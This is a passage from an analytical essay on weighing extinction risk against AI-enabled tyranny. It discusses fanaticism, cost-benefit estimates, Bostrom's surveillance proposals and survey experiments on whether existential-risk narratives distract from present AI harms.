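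*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for the reckless option, which it calls fanaticism. In one case, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund physics research with a minute chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but he doubts people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

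His main argument is that the alternatives are worse. If the value of happy lives levels off as their number grows, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how many happy lives there have already been, so a donor might have to study the population of ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson defends this argument against recent objections in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The argument is a real difficulty for anyone who wants a limit on value, although many people will find this dependence on the past easier to accept than letting someone die of malaria for the sake of a gamble that has almost no chance of success.

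These puzzles are less serious for a government than for a private donor. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is large enough to matter in public policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, often uses lifetime cancer risks of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million to decide how thoroughly to clean up polluted land. But a donor who gave $2,000 towards the $100 billion inspections would reduce the probability of the chain by about 1 in 5 trillion, if each dollar did equal good. Counting only people alive today, the gift would save 0.002 lives on average, far fewer than the same money would save by preventing malaria. On Bostrom's numbers, it would save 2,000. A donor who chooses the inspections because of the larger figure is close to the fanaticism that Wilkinson defends.

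Cheap precautions can be worth taking even if this question remains unsettled. Bales, for instance, asked only for further study of the polycrisis he described, and that study would be worth funding even if the catastrophe were very unlikely.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments should set aside most of this philosophy. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they say the argument about future people "overshoots", because it would require people now alive to accept extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject those sacrifices, so a democracy can't base its policy on the argument.

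They instead calculate the risk to people alive today. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, combined with his 5 percent estimate for full-scale nuclear war, give at least a 17 percent chance that a catastrophe will kill 5 billion or more people over a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

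If those figures are right, a programme that cut the danger by a tenth would save about 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on this kind of calculation would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave great weight to future people.

Their calculation gives much less support to work on the tyranny chain. Even if the chain ran its course within the lifetimes of people now alive, a probability of 1 in 10,000 would mean 34,000 American deaths on average. Cutting that probability by a tenth would be worth about $34 billion, a hundredth as much as the general programme. This figure leaves out the harm of living under the tyranny. If each American would pay $1,000 to reduce the chance of domination from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, that reduction would be worth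 $340 billion. The case for protecting people now alive from tyranny therefore depends more on the harm of living under it than on the risk of extinction.

### When the risk of extinction changes a decision

In the worked example, domination has a 5 percent chance and extinction through collapse has a 0.01 percent chance. Among the 8.3 billion people now alive, the expected number dominated is 415 million and the expected number killed by extinction is 830,000. The risk of extinction therefore matters more only if dying is over 500 times as bad as living under the regime.

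Counting future people makes both extinction and permanent rule more important, but permanent rule happens in 400 of the 100,000 futures, compared with 10 for extinction through collapse. Both ways of counting therefore give strong reasons to stop people from using AI to seize power, and those reasons don't depend mainly on the risk of extinction. Courts, a free press and checks on military AI would be worth defending even if tyranny could never lead to extinction.

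The risk of extinction matters more to the case for measures that help only after a collapse. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges to help civilisation recover, which would do little for most people alive today. They suggest that those who care about future generations try to persuade the public to pay for such refuges. Secure stores of seed and manuals for farming without machines are similar, since they would not free anyone from a dictator but might keep survivors alive.

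The risk of extinction could also affect how other countries treat an existing tyranny. A government that cares only about ending oppression might want the regime to fall as fast as possible, but one that also fears extinction would want to know who would control the regime's nuclear and biological weapons afterwards. It might offer the generals safe exile in return for the weapons, even though the generals' victims would want them tried.

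The hardest decision is whether to accept a greater risk of tyranny to reduce another risk of extinction. This trade-off is clearest in decisions about surveillance.

### Surveillance as protection from catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

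Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably stop states from doing so, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting to destroy everything. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so it might not threaten extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

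If someone discovered an easy way to make bombs capable of mass destruction, ordinary policing would not be enough, because the police would have to stop practically every attempt to use one. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, since a handful could still do enormous damage. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this system would cost about 1 percent of world output.

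Bostrom recognises that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". But waiting for a clear threat might be fatal, because there might be only hours or days to respond after someone published a dangerous discovery. One compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would also make oppression more likely.

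Caplan worries that totalitarians use fear of catastrophe to win consent. As 80,000 Hours summarises his view, fascists and communists both persuaded large movements that the world faced a grave danger, that only great sacrifices could overcome it, and that those sacrifices required total control. Fear of an engineered pandemic could likewise lead governments to unite and watch everyone. Caplan therefore opposes merging countries into larger unions and recommends protecting individual liberties and teaching people about past totalitarian regimes.

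There is some historical support for his view. The day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Hitler's government used the supposed threat of a communist uprising to suspend civil liberties, and it never restored them. But fear doesn't always lead to tyranny. Britain was in far greater danger in 1940 than Germany had been in 1933, and its government used harsh emergency powers to detain thousands of people without trial. Parliament and the voters could still remove the people who held those powers, and the prime minister lost a free election in 1945.

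Bostrom expects that after easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, about the same ratio as in the earlier example of software that flags future protest organisers. Fear might thus lead people to accept mass detention by a democratic government, though they would call the same policy tyranny under a dictator.

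A simple test shows what the trade-off depends on. Let b be the chance that individuals or small groups cause an existential catastrophe this century, and s the share of that danger that surveillance would remove. Let t be the extra chance of permanent tyranny that surveillance would create, and w how bad that tyranny would be compared with extinction, with 1 meaning equally bad. Leaving aside the everyday harm of being watched, surveillance is worth having only if:

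b × s > t × w

Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent. If half of that risk comes from individuals and small groups, and surveillance would prevent 60 percent of their share, surveillance would remove 1 percentage point of risk. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, surveillance does more good than harm only if it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by less than 1 point. Clare put that chance at about 0.3 percent. Tripling it would add 0.6 points, so surveillance would still be justified, but making it five times as likely would add about 1.2 points, and surveillance would not be. Nobody can estimate the effect precisely enough to choose between those answers. The case for surveillance is stronger for people who would much rather live under a dictator than die, because they would give tyranny less weight relative to extinction.

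Surveillance would also do little about the weapons that governments make. The Soviet state watched its citizens closely while secretly producing tonnes of smallpox. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even worsen conflict between states, as conscription and war propaganda did in the past. His answer is strong global governance as well as surveillance. Having both would remove two of the main obstacles to a world tyranny.

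*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply of the same name on the blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether the danger is growing. Its author had not seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and feared that planning for extreme cases leads to bad policy. AI that gives more people the skills to make biological weapons is a reason to expect such a trend. But a trend towards more dangerous terrorism would fall well short of proving that anyone could destroy civilisation.

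80,000 Hours is unsure how to balance the two dangers and recommends work on surveillance that is compatible with privacy and public oversight. Narrow measures are a better place to start than watching everyone. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody would need their own machine. This would make it harder to build a virus, and a list of laboratory orders would be of little use to a would-be dictator. But police could use cameras in every home against any opponent of the government. That is a strong reason to reject such cameras unless no narrower measure would protect against a specific danger, and even then, courts and voters should be able to shut them down.

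### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think discussing extinction is itself harmful. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and urged people to concentrate on AI's actual risks. In an essay for *Noema* magazine, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws, funders have limited money, and everyone has limited attention. They also argued that rules designed for one danger can worsen another. For example, banning the free release of AI models might help contain a rogue system, but it could also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent.

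Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They accept some research on extinction but oppose making it a global priority, and point out that societies spend little on asteroids for the same reason. But asteroids better support the case for acting on small risks. By one estimate that Thorstad cites, early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved, counting future people. A small programme against an unlikely disaster can be very good value without being a top priority.

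Their criticism is mainly about rogue superintelligence. They list mass surveillance and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among the present dangers that need more attention. Someone who opposes AI-driven oppression because it might lead to extinction would therefore often support the same measures as they do.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news changes what the public worries about, using three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants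 in the first experiment then rated what AI could do. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much impact they would have, and those in the third rated all three.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, with p-values adjusted for the large number of comparisons.

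| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

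If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. Only one did, by 0.42 points out of 10 in the second experiment. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants there also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments and funders, because a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose between dangers, while a person filling in a survey can rate them all highly. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned about this limited time and money. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, not after years of news coverage. In the University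 of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Campaigners may also find that talk of extinction doesn't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They did not study messages about tyranny, but a camera outside someone's home is much easier to connect to daily life than extinction is.
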